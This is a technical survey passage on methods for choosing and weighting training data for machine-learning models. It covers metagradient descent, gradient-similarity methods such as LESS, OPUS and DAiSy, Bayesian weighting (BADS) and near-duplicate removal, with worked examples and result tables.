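*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the final model's loss through every step of training. Standard software would have to store the network's state at each step. The paper's algorithm, REPLAY, stores only a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. It divides the run into $k$ segments, saves the state at the start of each, and works backwards, dividing each segment again when it reaches it.

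For $T$ steps, REPLAY stores about $k\log_k T$ states and runs the training $1+\log_k T$ times. With $T=4{,}096$ and $k=16$, it stores 48 states and runs the training four times. A common optimiser keeps three numbers per parameter, so one state of a billion-parameter model takes about 12 gigabytes. Storing all 4,096 states would take 49 terabytes, while storing 48 takes less than 0.6 terabytes.

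Even an exact derivative can be useless when a tiny change to the data can make a long training run produce a quite different model. For this reason, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite derivatives with ordinary training. They had to make training smoother, for example by using wider networks and shrinking the final layer's output, which slightly reduced accuracy.

To select data, the algorithm gives each example a whole-number count of how many times it appears in training. The derivative of the loss on a target set with respect to each count estimates whether one more copy of that example would raise or lower the loss. The algorithm then picks a random share of the examples, adds one copy of each example that would lower the loss, removes one copy of each that would raise it, and trains again.

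This method was tested on the smallest version of DataComp, a competition to choose training data for models that match images with captions. It improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on training on random data. The target set came from spare examples of the competition's tasks, so the result applies to a developer who knows exactly what the model will have to do.

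Differentiating through the training run has also been used to select instructions with answers for training Gemma-2B, a language model. Accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, was 35.2% with all the data and 36.7% with the selected data. On MMLU it rose from 41.2% to 42.5%. LESS, which needs less compute because it compares gradients without differentiating through the run, reached 35.2% on BBH and 41.8% on MMLU.

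DataRater's scorer can rate new documents, while a count applies only to its own example. Recomputing a count for every document in a web crawl would take far too much compute, because each update requires several training runs.

### Looking too few steps ahead

A short look-ahead favours whatever reduces the trusted loss soonest. Wu, Ren and colleagues found this in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), where they used meta-gradients to set the learning rate. Even with a look-ahead of 100 steps, the resulting rates were too small by several orders of magnitude. Small steps reduce the noise immediately, but larger ones make more progress over a full run. Example weights could cause the same problem by shrinking every step, which is one reason Ren and colleagues make them sum to one.

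Das and colleagues show that a short look-ahead can also favour the wrong data. In their example, a model with one parameter $\theta$ trains on two sources. Source 1 is identical to the trusted data, with loss $\theta^2/2$, and source 2 has loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$, so all the weight should go to source 1.

If training starts at $\theta=-10$, the trusted gradient is −10 and the gradients of the sources are −10 and −11. The dot products are 100 for source 1 and 110 for source 2, so a one-step method favors source 2. Both sources move $\theta$ in the right direction, but source 2 moves it faster because its optimum is further away. Das and colleagues adjust the weights gradually, so such errors build up. They prove that if training starts far enough away, the weight of source 1 goes to zero, whereas a longer look-ahead brings it close to one.

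Ren and colleagues' method would recover in this example because it computes new weights at every step. Once $\theta$ passes zero, source 2's dot product becomes negative, so the method gives that source no weight. The risk is greater for methods that carry weights or a scorer from one step to the next.

In a test on handwritten digits, Das and colleagues used three sources: ordinary images, rotated images and images with wrong labels. The trusted images were rotated. With a short look-ahead, the rotated source got too little weight and the loss was high. A moderate look-ahead did best, and a very long one left too few updates to the weights.

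According to their theory, when gradients are noisy, the best look-ahead grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of training steps. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 steps would lengthen it about 2.5 times. The proof assumes that each source's loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks.

Calian and colleagues found that looking two, four or eight steps ahead gave very similar scorers. But eight steps is short compared with the 48,000 they used to train a billion-parameter model, so this does not rule out a bias from looking only a few steps ahead. Using more steps can also make the derivatives less accurate before they improve. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) analyses why this happens and shows that leaving out the early steps helps.

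### Memory

Differentiating through training steps takes far more memory than training alone. DataRater relied on a technique from *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) that can cut memory use by up to 90% and running time by up to 25%. Even so, training the scorer took 64 of Google's specialised processors. Calian and colleagues could use language models with 27 billion parameters only by restricting each update to a small set of directions.

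Large models also need to be split across processors, so no single processor normally holds an example's full gradient. Liang and colleagues had to add a way for *DataFlex* to gather the pieces, and they run gradient-based selection only at intervals to limit the overhead.

### Fitting the trusted set too closely

Ren and colleagues prove that their method never increases the trusted loss if the steps are small enough and every update uses the whole trusted set. A falling trusted loss is therefore not evidence that the network is improving on new data. Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting when they adjusted 270,679 counts to fit a handful of target examples. They used a second held-out set to choose settings such as the number of updates, a sensible precaution for any of these methods.

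A large scorer needs much more held-out data than a small one. DataRater's scorer had 50 million parameters and used roughly two billion tokens of held-out text for each of its eight language models. No one could check that much text by hand, so a small trusted set is better suited to methods that learn fewer parameters, such as Meta-Weight-Net.

Scorers can also fail because of their training objective. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) studied ScaleBiO, which avoids differentiating through training steps. ScaleBiO trains two copies of a language model, one on the training data alone and one on both the training data and the trusted set. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much lower example $i$'s loss is under the second copy. The method raises the weight of examples whose $\Delta_i$ is above the current weighted average.

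As examples with above-average values gain weight, the weighted average rises and fewer examples exceed it. With values of 3, 2, 1 and −1 and equal weights, the average is 1.25, so the first two examples gain weight. Once the average passes 2, only the first gains. Du and colleagues prove that nearly all the weight ends up on one example when each example has its own weight and both copies are fixed. On a mix of mathematics problems and unsafe text, a scorer trained this way first got better at finding the unsafe text, then got worse, ending at about 60% accuracy.

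They instead trained the scorer to predict each $\Delta_i$ directly, which gave 98% accuracy on both seen and unseen examples. They also used scorers to pick out harmful examples from a dataset that the scorers had not been trained on. Chatbots trained on 1,000 of the examples picked by the new scorer complied with 48.5% of harmful requests, compared with 29.3% for random examples and 23.9% for ScaleBiO's objective. A higher compliance rate means the scorer found more of the harmful data. Calian and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each dataset, so their results do not show whether DataRater would transfer to a new one.

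### Errors in the trusted set

A wrong trusted label pushes the weights in the wrong direction. In the example with two parameters, suppose 30% of the trusted examples are wrong and have an average gradient of (−2, 1), while the rest still average (1, 0). The trusted gradient becomes (0.1, 0.3). The three training examples now have dot products of 0.5, 0.8 and −0.55, and weights of 0.38, 0.62 and 0, so the second example gets the most weight when it should get none.

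Much smaller error rates can matter late in training. If the network gives a trusted example's correct label a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to that label's score is only −0.01. If the example is mislabeled, the derivative for the wrong label's score is about −0.99. One wrong label in a hundred can then contribute as much to the gradient as the other 99 labels combined. Evenly spread errors partly cancel, but ten or twenty images are too few for that.

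Gaps in the trusted set also distort the weights. If the set contains no Swahili pages, the weight of a Swahili recipe depends on how closely it happens to resemble pages in other languages. Calian and colleagues warn that a scorer can amplify such gaps by giving low scores to material about groups the held-out data underrepresents.

A person should review any trusted example with an unusually high loss and decide whether to remove it. Removing all such examples automatically would again confuse rare examples with mislabelled ones.

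## Cheaper estimates of what an example is worth

Even with a perfect trusted set, differentiating through training steps takes too much time and memory for most large models. The dot product of an example's gradient with the trusted-set gradient estimates whether training on the example would help, so several methods compute only this product or train a small model to predict it. Bayesian methods avoid the nested optimisation by treating the example weights as unknown quantities and inferring them together with the network's parameters.

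### Storing compressed gradients

LESS selects instruction-answer pairs for fine-tuning a language model. It first trains the model briefly on a random subset of the candidate pairs. It then computes, compresses and stores the gradient of every candidate. It does the same for a few examples of the target task, and keeps the candidates whose gradients are closest in direction to those of the target examples.

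Compression is what makes the storage affordable. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a model with three billion parameters takes 6 gigabytes, so a million examples would take 6 petabytes. A random projection replaces each gradient with a few thousand totals. In one version, CountSketch, the software assigns every parameter $i$ to a random total $h(i)$ and a random sign $s_i$, then adds or subtracts the parameter's derivative accordingly. If $\Pi g$ is the compressed form of gradient $g$, then

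$$\Pi g\cdot\Pi g'=\sum_i g_i g'_i+\sum_{i\neq j,\;h(i)=h(j)} s_i s_j\,g_i g'_j.$$

The first sum is the true dot product, and the second averages to zero because the signs are random. With 8,192 totals, a million compressed gradients take only 16 gigabytes, and the developer can later compare the stored gradients with a new target task.

Xu, Lee and colleagues point out, however, that the selection may not be the best one because the scores use gradients from a briefly trained network. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) adds that fixed scores ignore the order of training. Liang and colleagues instead run LESS during training and recompute its scores at intervals. In their tests on two language models, with three and seven billion parameters, methods that reselect in this way scored higher on MMLU than training on all the data.

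### Predicting influence from the text

MATES, a method for pretraining, measures the influence of a sample of documents and trains a small model to predict it for the rest. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) ran it on a language model with 124 million parameters. Training pauses every 32,000 steps. For each sampled document, the software copies the current model, takes one training step on that document and measures the loss on the target texts. It then trains the small model, BERT, to predict these effects from the documents' text. BERT scores five times as much text as the next stage needs, and a random draw that favours high scores selects a fifth of it.

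This measures the effect of a step directly, but it takes a lot of compute. The first pause, with 80,000 sampled documents, took 8.7 GPU-hours, and later ones, with 20,000, took about 4.6. The extra 60,000 documents took about 4 hours, which suggests that only about 1.3 of the later 4.6 hours depend on the number of samples. The rest is presumably mostly spent running BERT over the pool. That part would not grow with the language model, so MATES should add proportionally less compute to the training of a larger model than it did in this test.

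### Selecting at every step

*GREATS* (2024) selects examples at each training step by estimating how much they would reduce a validation loss. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the optimisers used for large models. These optimisers rescale the gradient, so the parameter update an example produces can point in a different direction from its raw gradient.

In the main experiments, OPUS reads 32 sequences of text per step and keeps 16. The software runs the first 512 tokens of each through the network, along with a few target sequences, and compresses the gradients. Let $u_z$ be the gradient of candidate $z$ after the optimiser's rescaling, $g$ the target gradient, and $G$ the sum of $u$ over the sequences already chosen. With learning rate $\eta$, the score is

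$$U_z=\eta\,u_z\cdot g-\eta^2\,u_z\cdot G.$$

The first term estimates how much the candidate would reduce the target loss. The second penalizes the candidate for pushing the parameters in the same direction as sequences already in the batch. OPUS samples the next sequence with probability proportional to $e^{U_z/\tau}$, updates the penalty and repeats.

Suppose $\eta=0.5$ and the target gradient is (1, 1). Two nearly identical football reports have rescaled gradients of (2, 0.1) and (2, 0), and a recipe has (0, 1.5). Their scores are 1.05, 1.0 and 0.75. Once the first report is in the batch, the second report's score drops to 0, while the recipe's score drops only to 0.71.

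The target sequences come from 30 million tokens of pretraining documents that most resemble the validation questions of ten tests. Wang and colleagues prefer these documents to the questions themselves, whose gradients are noisier and less like those of web text. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb, average accuracy on the ten tests was 40.29% with random selection and 41.75% with OPUS. They also further trained an eight-billion-parameter model on scientific text, and 0.5 billion tokens chosen by OPUS gave better results than all 3 billion.

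Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 4.7%. Fan and Jaggi, however, found that OPUS made each step 4.35 times as long when it selected sequences and 7.3 times as long when it selected documents. Sequence length explains part of the gap. Scoring the first 512 tokens of each of 32 candidates adds 16,384 tokens, which is 4% of the tokens in 16 training sequences of 24,576 tokens, the longest that Wang and colleagues used. With Fan and Jaggi's 2,048-token sequences, it is 50%, not counting the computation needed to compress gradients. A drawback of keeping the overhead low this way is that a sequence of 24,576 tokens may contain perhaps twenty documents, and OPUS judges them all by the opening of one.

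### One training step with DAiSy

DAiSy gets its scores almost for free, from gradients that ordinary training computes anyway. Before training, a small language model turns every document into an embedding of 768 numbers. Ordinary training then runs for 2,500 steps while the gradients settle. After the scorer has its first labels, a step goes as follows:

1. The software draws candidates with $\lambda$ times as many tokens as the batch needs.
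2. A linear scorer multiplies each candidate's 768 numbers by learned coefficients and adds them up. The highest-scoring documents form the batch.
3. The language model trains on the batch as usual.
4. On every fourth step, the software also computes the dot product of each document's gradient with the target gradient, rescaled as the optimiser would do. It does this layer by layer during the backward pass, without storing any document's full gradient.
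5. It converts the dot products to ranks and updates the scorer to predict them.

The software recomputes the target gradient every 200 steps and solves for new coefficients every ten steps. A document whose dot product ranks $r$-th from the bottom among $n$ gets the label $\Phi^{-1}\big((r-\tfrac12)/n\big)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The best of 100 documents gets 2.58 however extreme its dot product is. Without this conversion, a few outliers could dominate the fit.

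The coefficients come from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. A label's influence is multiplied by $\gamma$ at each later labelled step. With the usual $\gamma=0.999$, it halves after about 2,800 training steps.

Computing the dot products adds 5.0% to the arithmetic, and refreshing the target gradient adds 0.6%. The scorer never runs the language model on documents it rejects, so it can score many more candidates than OPUS.

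### What DAiSy gained

Fan and Jaggi trained models with 720 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb. The target was a sample of training questions and answers from five reasoning tests. It did not include LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. As a baseline, they selected documents by how similar their embeddings were to the target's average embedding, which never changes.

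| Selection | Candidates per document kept | Accuracy on the five target tests | LAMBADA | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 55.1% | 42.9% | 2.59 |
| Fixed similarity | 4 | 58.3% | 44.7% | 2.71 |
| DAiSy | 4 | 58.8% | 46.6% | 2.71 |
| Fixed similarity | 64 | 60.7% | 32.9% | 3.02 |
| DAiSy | 64 | 63.1% | 37.6% | 2.99 |

With four candidates per document, fixed similarity achieved most of DAiSy's gain on the target tests. DAiSy's advantage grew with stricter selection, but the loss on ordinary web text rose, and accuracy on LAMBADA fell below that of random selection. Results did not worsen on two other tests outside the target, one of science questions and one of what pronouns refer to.

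A target made of test questions suits only a developer who knows what the tests will be, so Fan and Jaggi also used 721 highly rated web pages from FineWeb-Edu as the target. With 64 candidates per document, DAiSy then averaged 53.1% accuracy over eight tests, compared with 49.0% for random selection. Training only on pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier accepts gave 52.2%, so a fixed filter achieved about three-quarters of the gain. With four candidates, DAiSy reached 51.7%, below the fixed filter. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

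The lead over random selection remained after five epochs of instruction tuning and was 2.0 to 4.8 points when the questions were in chat format. In a test on smaller models, selecting data to match a target of ordinary web pages spread evenly over 16 topics gave no gain, which is expected when the target resembles a random sample.

DAiSy can select an unbalanced mix of languages even when its target is balanced. On web text in six languages, with 16 candidates per document and test questions from all six as the target, about 80% of the tokens it selected were Chinese, and the loss on the other five languages rose. When only ten billion tokens were available, a scorer with $\gamma=0.999$ kept choosing the same documents until the model overfitted. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.9, which halves a label's influence in about 26 steps, worked best.

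The table gives the cost of training the 124-million-parameter model on the same number of tokens with each method.

| Method | GPU-hours | Compared with ordinary training | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.8 | 1 | 16.2 GiB |
| Fixed similarity, 4 candidates | 32.8 | 1.14 | 16.2 GiB |
| DAiSy, 4 candidates | 33.7 | 1.17 | 21.2 GiB |
| DAiSy, 64 candidates | 43.4 | 1.51 | 21.1 GiB |
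| MATES | 66.5 | 2.31 | 27.7 GiB |
| OPUS, choosing sequences | about 125 | 4.35 | 17.2 GiB |
| OPUS, choosing documents | about 209 | 7.27 | 51.6 GiB |

DAiSy slows training by more than its extra arithmetic alone would, because the software also has to load more documents' embeddings. This overhead matters less for larger models. At 720 million parameters, DAiSy took 6% longer than ordinary training when it used four candidates and 12% longer when it used 64.

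Ordinary training took 28.8 GPU-hours and reached a loss of 3.52 on the target tests. In the same time, MATES reached 3.57 and OPUS reached 3.63. DAiSy with four candidates reached 3.30 in 33.7 hours. MATES beats random selection when both use the same number of tokens, with a loss of 3.44, so its problem here is the compute needed for scoring. Fan and Jaggi ran the competing methods themselves on a model much smaller than those OPUS was designed for, which probably makes the comparison harsher than it would be with larger models.

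### Keeping every example

ADAPT, the online method from *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training*, multiplies each example's loss by a weight based on the example's similarity to a validation set. The weights emphasize broad patterns early in training and finer differences in meaning later. ADAPT outperformed offline selection and mixing at equal computation in both instruction tuning and pretraining, and it also outperformed earlier online methods.

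Unlike an offline filter, ADAPT changes its weights over time and keeps all the data. Fan and Jaggi's results suggest that changing the scores matters little under mild selection, since fixed similarity did almost as well as DAiSy with four candidates. Some of ADAPT's advantage may therefore come from the examples a filter would discard. Like any re-weighting method, though, it uses computation even on examples with very small weights.

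### Inferring the weights

BADS, the Bayesian method of Xu, Lee and colleagues, has no trial step. It describes the weights $w$ and the parameters $\theta$ by a joint probability distribution, given the pool and the trusted set. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on pool example $i$ and $\ell_j^{V}$ for the loss on trusted example $j$. The distribution is

$$p(\theta,w\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p(w)\;p(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i w_i\ell_i(\theta)}\;e^{-\sum_j \ell_j^{V}(\theta)}.$$

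Parameters are probable if they fit both the weighted pool and the trusted set. The factor $p(\theta)$ favours small parameters, and $p(w)$ sets roughly how many examples to keep:

$$p(w)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i-\beta N\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $\beta$ is the fraction of examples to keep, and $\sigma$ is how far the total may deviate. Without such a prior, most weights shrank to zero in early experiments.

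Langevin dynamics draws samples from a distribution by adding random noise to gradient steps. With step size $\eta$ and standard normal noise $\epsilon$, the two updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\theta\Big[\ln p(\theta)-\sum_i w_i\ell_i-\sum_j\ell_j^{V}\Big]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon_\theta,$$

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[\frac{\beta N-\sum_k w_k}{\sigma^2}-\ell_i\Big]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon_i.$$

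In practice, we estimate the sums from minibatches and use a running average of recent weights to approximate the terms of $\sum_k w_k$ outside the current minibatch. A small network usually computes each weight from the example's embedding, so it can also weight new examples without retraining.

BADS needs less memory because neither update differentiates through a training step. Xu, Lee and colleagues prove that the exact version converges to the distribution under smoothness assumptions on the losses. Their experiments use almost no noise and keep only the final parameters and weights, so in practice the method is close to ordinary gradient descent on both.

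### When low loss is the wrong signal

Apart from the noise, an example's weight rises if its loss is below $(\beta N-\sum_k w_k)/\sigma^2$ and falls if its loss is above. This is the rule of self-paced learning, with a cut-off that falls as the total weight rises. In the test on handwritten digits, $\beta N$ is 25 and $\sigma$ is 0.25, so the cut-off is 1.6 when the weights add up to 24.9 and 0.8 when they add up to 24.95.

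The trusted set affects the weights only through the network, which trains on the checked examples as well as the pool. Pool examples that resemble the checked ones therefore get a low loss and more weight. A language classifier trained partly on checked pages in Swahili and Danish should soon assign a low loss to a Swahili recipe and a high loss to a Danish forecast labelled "Norwegian". Self-paced learning without a trusted set would probably skip both pages.

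The rule fails for useful examples that are harder than anything in the trusted set. If the trusted set has only short, simple Swahili pages, a Swahili legal text may keep a high loss and lose its weight, so the network never learns to model it. The rule also favors examples from which the network has little left to learn. It favors an English news report with a loss of 0.01 as much as any other example, whereas gradient methods would give the report almost no weight because its gradient is so small.

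Part of this problem comes from a simplification in the derivation. The method starts from a distribution of $\theta$ given the weights, which needs a normalising constant that depends on those weights. The weight update leaves this constant out. Keeping it would replace $-\ell_i(\theta)$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim p(\theta'\mid w,\,\text{pool})}\big[\ell_i(\theta')\big]-\ell_i(\theta).$$

An example would then gain weight if its loss is lower under the current network than under networks that fit only the weighted pool. Like reducible loss, this rule compares losses across models, so it would not favour an example just for being easy. But it would require estimating the average loss over a distribution of networks, which is the kind of computation BADS avoids.

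Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, use nearly the opposite rule late in fine-tuning. Leaving out a term for diversity, their weights are proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{-\lambda\,\ell_i^{\text{original}}+(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i^{\text{current}}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ usually falls from 1 to 0 during training. Early on, the method favours examples the original model already handled well, to limit forgetting. Later it favours those the current model still gets wrong. With $\tau=1$, an example whose loss stays at 3 starts with about a seventh of the weight of one whose loss stays at 1, and ends with seven times as much. That makes sense when most labels are right, but on noisy data it would concentrate on the errors, where BADS is safer.

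### Tests of BADS

Xu, Lee and colleagues first trained a classifier on 4,975 handwritten nines and 25 fours, with 25 trusted images of each digit. BADS was the most accurate method, ahead of a bilevel method based on Ren and colleagues' trial step. But most methods exceeded 90% accuracy, and even training on the 50 trusted images alone did much better than adding them to the unweighted pool. With only five trusted images per digit, only BADS and the bilevel method exceeded 90%. The chosen $\beta$ of 0.005 amounts to 25 of the 5,000 training examples, which is the number of fours, and a developer would not normally know that number.

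The CIFAR-10 experiment used 40,000 training images, with 20%, 50% or 80% of their labels made wrong, and a trusted set of 10,000 correctly labelled images. With 20% wrong, all methods reached about 80% accuracy and BADS led only slightly. It led clearly at 50%, and at 80% it was 15 percentage points ahead of the bilevel method and 20 ahead of training without selection. The bilevel method learns more slowly, so the fixed limit of 20,000 steps put it at a disadvantage. The trusted set was also unusually large, at a fifth of all the images.

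When half or more of the labels are wrong, losses stay high, which makes the weight update push all the weights towards zero. To prevent this, Xu, Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.8 and made $\sigma$ very small, so $\beta$ no longer represents the share of useful examples in this setting. With a much larger $\sigma$, the wrong labels got more weight than the right ones.

In WebNLG, a model must turn structured facts, such as a person's name and birthplace, into sentences. The pool covered 16 subjects, and the trusted set had 30 examples from each of three other subjects. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference texts on a scale of 100, BADS scored 2 points higher than training on the pool with many copies of the trusted examples. Other methods were more than 5 points behind.

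A smaller version used only artists and cities for training, and athletes, politicians and astronauts for testing. BADS correctly gave artists more weight when $\beta$ was 0.05. At 0.2 it weighted the two subjects alike, and at 0.8 it gave cities more weight, so a poor choice of $\beta$ can reverse the selection.

The largest experiment was instruction tuning of OpenLLaMA 3B, a three-billion-parameter language model. The trusted sets had 285 questions for MMLU and 25 for each of the other benchmarks. AskLLM-O prompts an existing language model to rate how useful each training example is, without using a trusted set.

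| Training data | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25.2% | 33.8% | 64.7% | 52.0% |
| Random selection | 25.6% | 28.9% | 66.8% | 51.8% |
| AskLLM-O | 25.6% | 35.2% | 66.9% | 53.7% |
| BADS | 26.6% | 34.4% | 67.0% | 52.9% |

BADS beat ordinary tuning on all four tests, but by at most 2.4 points, and AskLLM-O scored highest on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. On MMLU, none of the models did much better than guessing, which gives 25%. On ARC-Easy, BADS was only 0.2 points better than random selection. These results show that BADS can run on a model of this size, for which the bilevel method needed more memory than was available, but they are weak evidence that BADS selects better data.

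### Memory and time

Xu, Lee and colleagues measured the resources needed for 100 training steps on WebNLG. CDS compares the losses of a model trained on clean data and one trained on noisy data. ClassAct uses small models to estimate how learnable each example is.

| Method | Memory | Time for 100 steps | Scoring beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 9.2 GB | 61 s | – |
| BADS | 14.7 GB | 61 s | – |
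| Bilevel | 22.4 GB | 113 s | – |
| CDS | 9.2 GB | 62 s | 700 s |
| AskLLM-O | 32.9 GB | 115 s | 13,932 s |
| ClassAct | 34.8 GB | 270 s | – |

BADS took no longer than ordinary training but used 60% more memory, because the weights or the weight network have to stay loaded. Xu, Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the number of settings that need careful tuning, including $\beta$, the learning rates and the relative influence of the pool and the trusted set. Trying several values of $\beta$ requires several training runs, which the table does not include. AskLLM-O's scores do not depend on the model being trained, so a developer can reuse them.

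### A pretrained model instead of a trusted set

*Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection* (Deng, Cui and Zhu, 2023) replaces the trusted set with a zero-shot predictor, a model that can do the task without having been trained on it. The paper uses CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names.

Let $p$ be the probability that the network in training gives to an example's label, and $\tilde p$ the probability from CLIP. The method estimates how uncertain the network's last layer is, draws several possible versions of that layer, and selects the examples with the highest

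$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\ln p]+(1-\alpha)\ln\tilde p-\ln\mathbb{E}[p].$$

The averages are over the different versions of the layer, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the network had no uncertainty, this would reduce to $(1-\alpha)(\ln\tilde p-\ln p)$, which is reducible loss with CLIP as the held-out model. An example scores high if CLIP gives its label a high probability and the network does not yet do so. Unlike the rule in BADS, this skips examples whose labels the network already predicts.

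Each step takes about as long as with RHO-LOSS, the original method for reducible loss, but this method doesn't require training a held-out model. On CIFAR-100 with 10% random label errors, the network reached 47.5% accuracy in 53 epochs, compared with 65 for RHO-LOSS and 116 for random selection. Without added errors, the network's final accuracy was 63%, although CLIP alone classified only 41.6% of the images correctly. This shows that a predictor can be useful for selection without being very accurate. On WebVision, final accuracy was up to 19% higher than with earlier selection methods.

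However, CLIP learned from web captions, so it may share their systematic errors. It also helps little with distinctions that captions rarely make, such as between two similar moths. A developer still needs someone who can label a few dozen photographs correctly for those distinctions.

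## Duplicates, coverage and the mix of sources

Most of the methods described so far score each example separately, which works badly when examples resemble one another. If the best document in the pool has a copy, both get the top score, but a model trained on one learns little from the other. Suppose a developer wants to keep three of these six pages.

| Page | Topic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: why dough rises | Yeast | 0.95 |
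| B: a copy of A on another site | Yeast | 0.95 |
| C: how yeast makes gas | Yeast | 0.92 |
| D: how to mend a puncture | Bicycles | 0.85 |
| E: how a drawbridge works | Bridges | 0.80 |
| F: a list of product codes | None | 0.10 |

The top three pages are all about yeast. Keeping A, D and E instead lowers the average score from 0.94 to 0.87 but covers three topics. Deleting the copy only partly solves the problem, since the top three would then be A, C and D, two of which are about yeast.

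### Exact copies and near-copies

The simplest way to remove exact duplicates is to compute a hash of each document, a short number determined by its text, and keep one document per hash. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that about 17% of the documents in its collection were exact duplicates. The collection included 99 Common Crawl snapshots, and removing the duplicates left 40.21 billion documents.

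A new date or a different menu changes a page's hash, so developers also look for documents that share most of their word sequences. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct sequences that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in at least one. For example, "Add the yeast to warm water and wait ten minutes" and the same sentence ending in "five minutes" each have six sequences of five words. Four occur in both sentences and eight in at least one, so the similarity is 0.5. For two 1,000-word documents that differ in one word in the middle, it is about 0.99.

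Comparing every pair of documents in the 200-billion-document DCLM pool would take 2 × 10²² comparisons. *TuneAhead* (2026), which suggests a similarity of 0.9 as a cut-off for duplicates, avoids this with MinHash. MinHash applies a hash function to every word sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Across two documents, every distinct sequence is equally likely to give the smallest result. The two minimums match if that sequence occurs in both documents, so the probability of a match equals the share of distinct sequences that the documents have in common, which is their Jaccard similarity $J$.

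*FineWeb2* (2025) uses 14 groups of eight hash functions. If two documents count as duplicates when all eight minimums match in at least one group, the probability of catching them is

$$1-(1-J^8)^{14}.$$

The chance that the software flags two documents as duplicates is 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and nearly 100% at 0.9. The software then keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates.

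A lower threshold would catch more copies. But *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) warns that it could also delete documents that share a passage but are otherwise unique, such as two essays that quote the same speech. Removing only the repeated passage avoids this. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Katherine Lee and colleagues that removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. It also cites Shilov and colleagues, who found that near-copies contribute about 80% as much to memorisation as exact copies.

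Deduplication helps some datasets more than others. FineWeb2 compared models trained on 350 billion tokens in several languages, before and after deduplication. Accuracy generally improved, but the gain varied greatly and did not depend on how much text a language had. Deliberately repeating some documents afterwards, based on how many copies the crawl had contained, helped even in languages where deduplication had not. The two steps are compatible because deduplication lets the developer choose how often a document appears, when otherwise the number of copies in the crawl would determine it.

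Small experiments on deduplication can also be misleading. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM's dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version by training models with 125 million parameters. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better when the learning rate was slightly higher.

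### Pages with the same meaning

A translation may share no word sequence with the original. To find such pairs, SemDeDup converts documents to embeddings, clusters them, and removes documents that are too close to another in the same cluster.

A translated page acts more like a duplicate of the original as models become more capable. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 web documents with those of altered versions, including translations. In small models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as the language. In more capable models, a page and its translation changed the parameters in increasingly similar directions, so training on both became more like training on one page twice.

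They estimate that $n$ documents spread evenly over $K$ meanings are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning rather than wording. With a million documents and 100,000 meanings, this gives about 910,000 if $\rho$ is 0.01 and 170,000 if it is 0.5. Large models also train on larger collections, and Kazdan and colleagues found that close neighbours become common much faster than expected beyond about ten million documents.

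This suggests that large models should benefit from removing pages with the same meaning, but average accuracy fell by about a point in two tests on smaller models. Both tests, in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2026) and *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), applied SemDeDup to the web dataset FineWeb. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to SemDeDup removing good pages along with bad ones, because good pages resemble one another as often as bad ones do. Lee and colleagues set the cut-off to remove half the data, far more than just translations and paraphrases, so a milder cut-off might have done less harm.

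### Choosing pages that differ

Some methods instead choose documents by how much they add to the selection. The simplest method divides the pool into clusters and takes some documents from each. But Lee and colleagues note that clusters are coarse, so this method can still miss a rare subject within a large cluster.

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, from September 2026, works with individual documents. Let $z$ be a candidate's embedding and $X$ a matrix with one row for each of the $n$ documents selected so far. The candidate's leverage score is

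$$\ell(z)=z^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{n}X^{\top}X+\varepsilon I\Big)^{-1}z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that ensures the inverse exists. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the selection has three yeast pages at (1, 0) and one bicycle page at (0, 1). Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the matrix in brackets has 0.75 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another yeast page scores 1/0.75, or 1.3, and another bicycle page scores 1/0.25, or 4. The effect is similar to class weights, but it needs no class labels.

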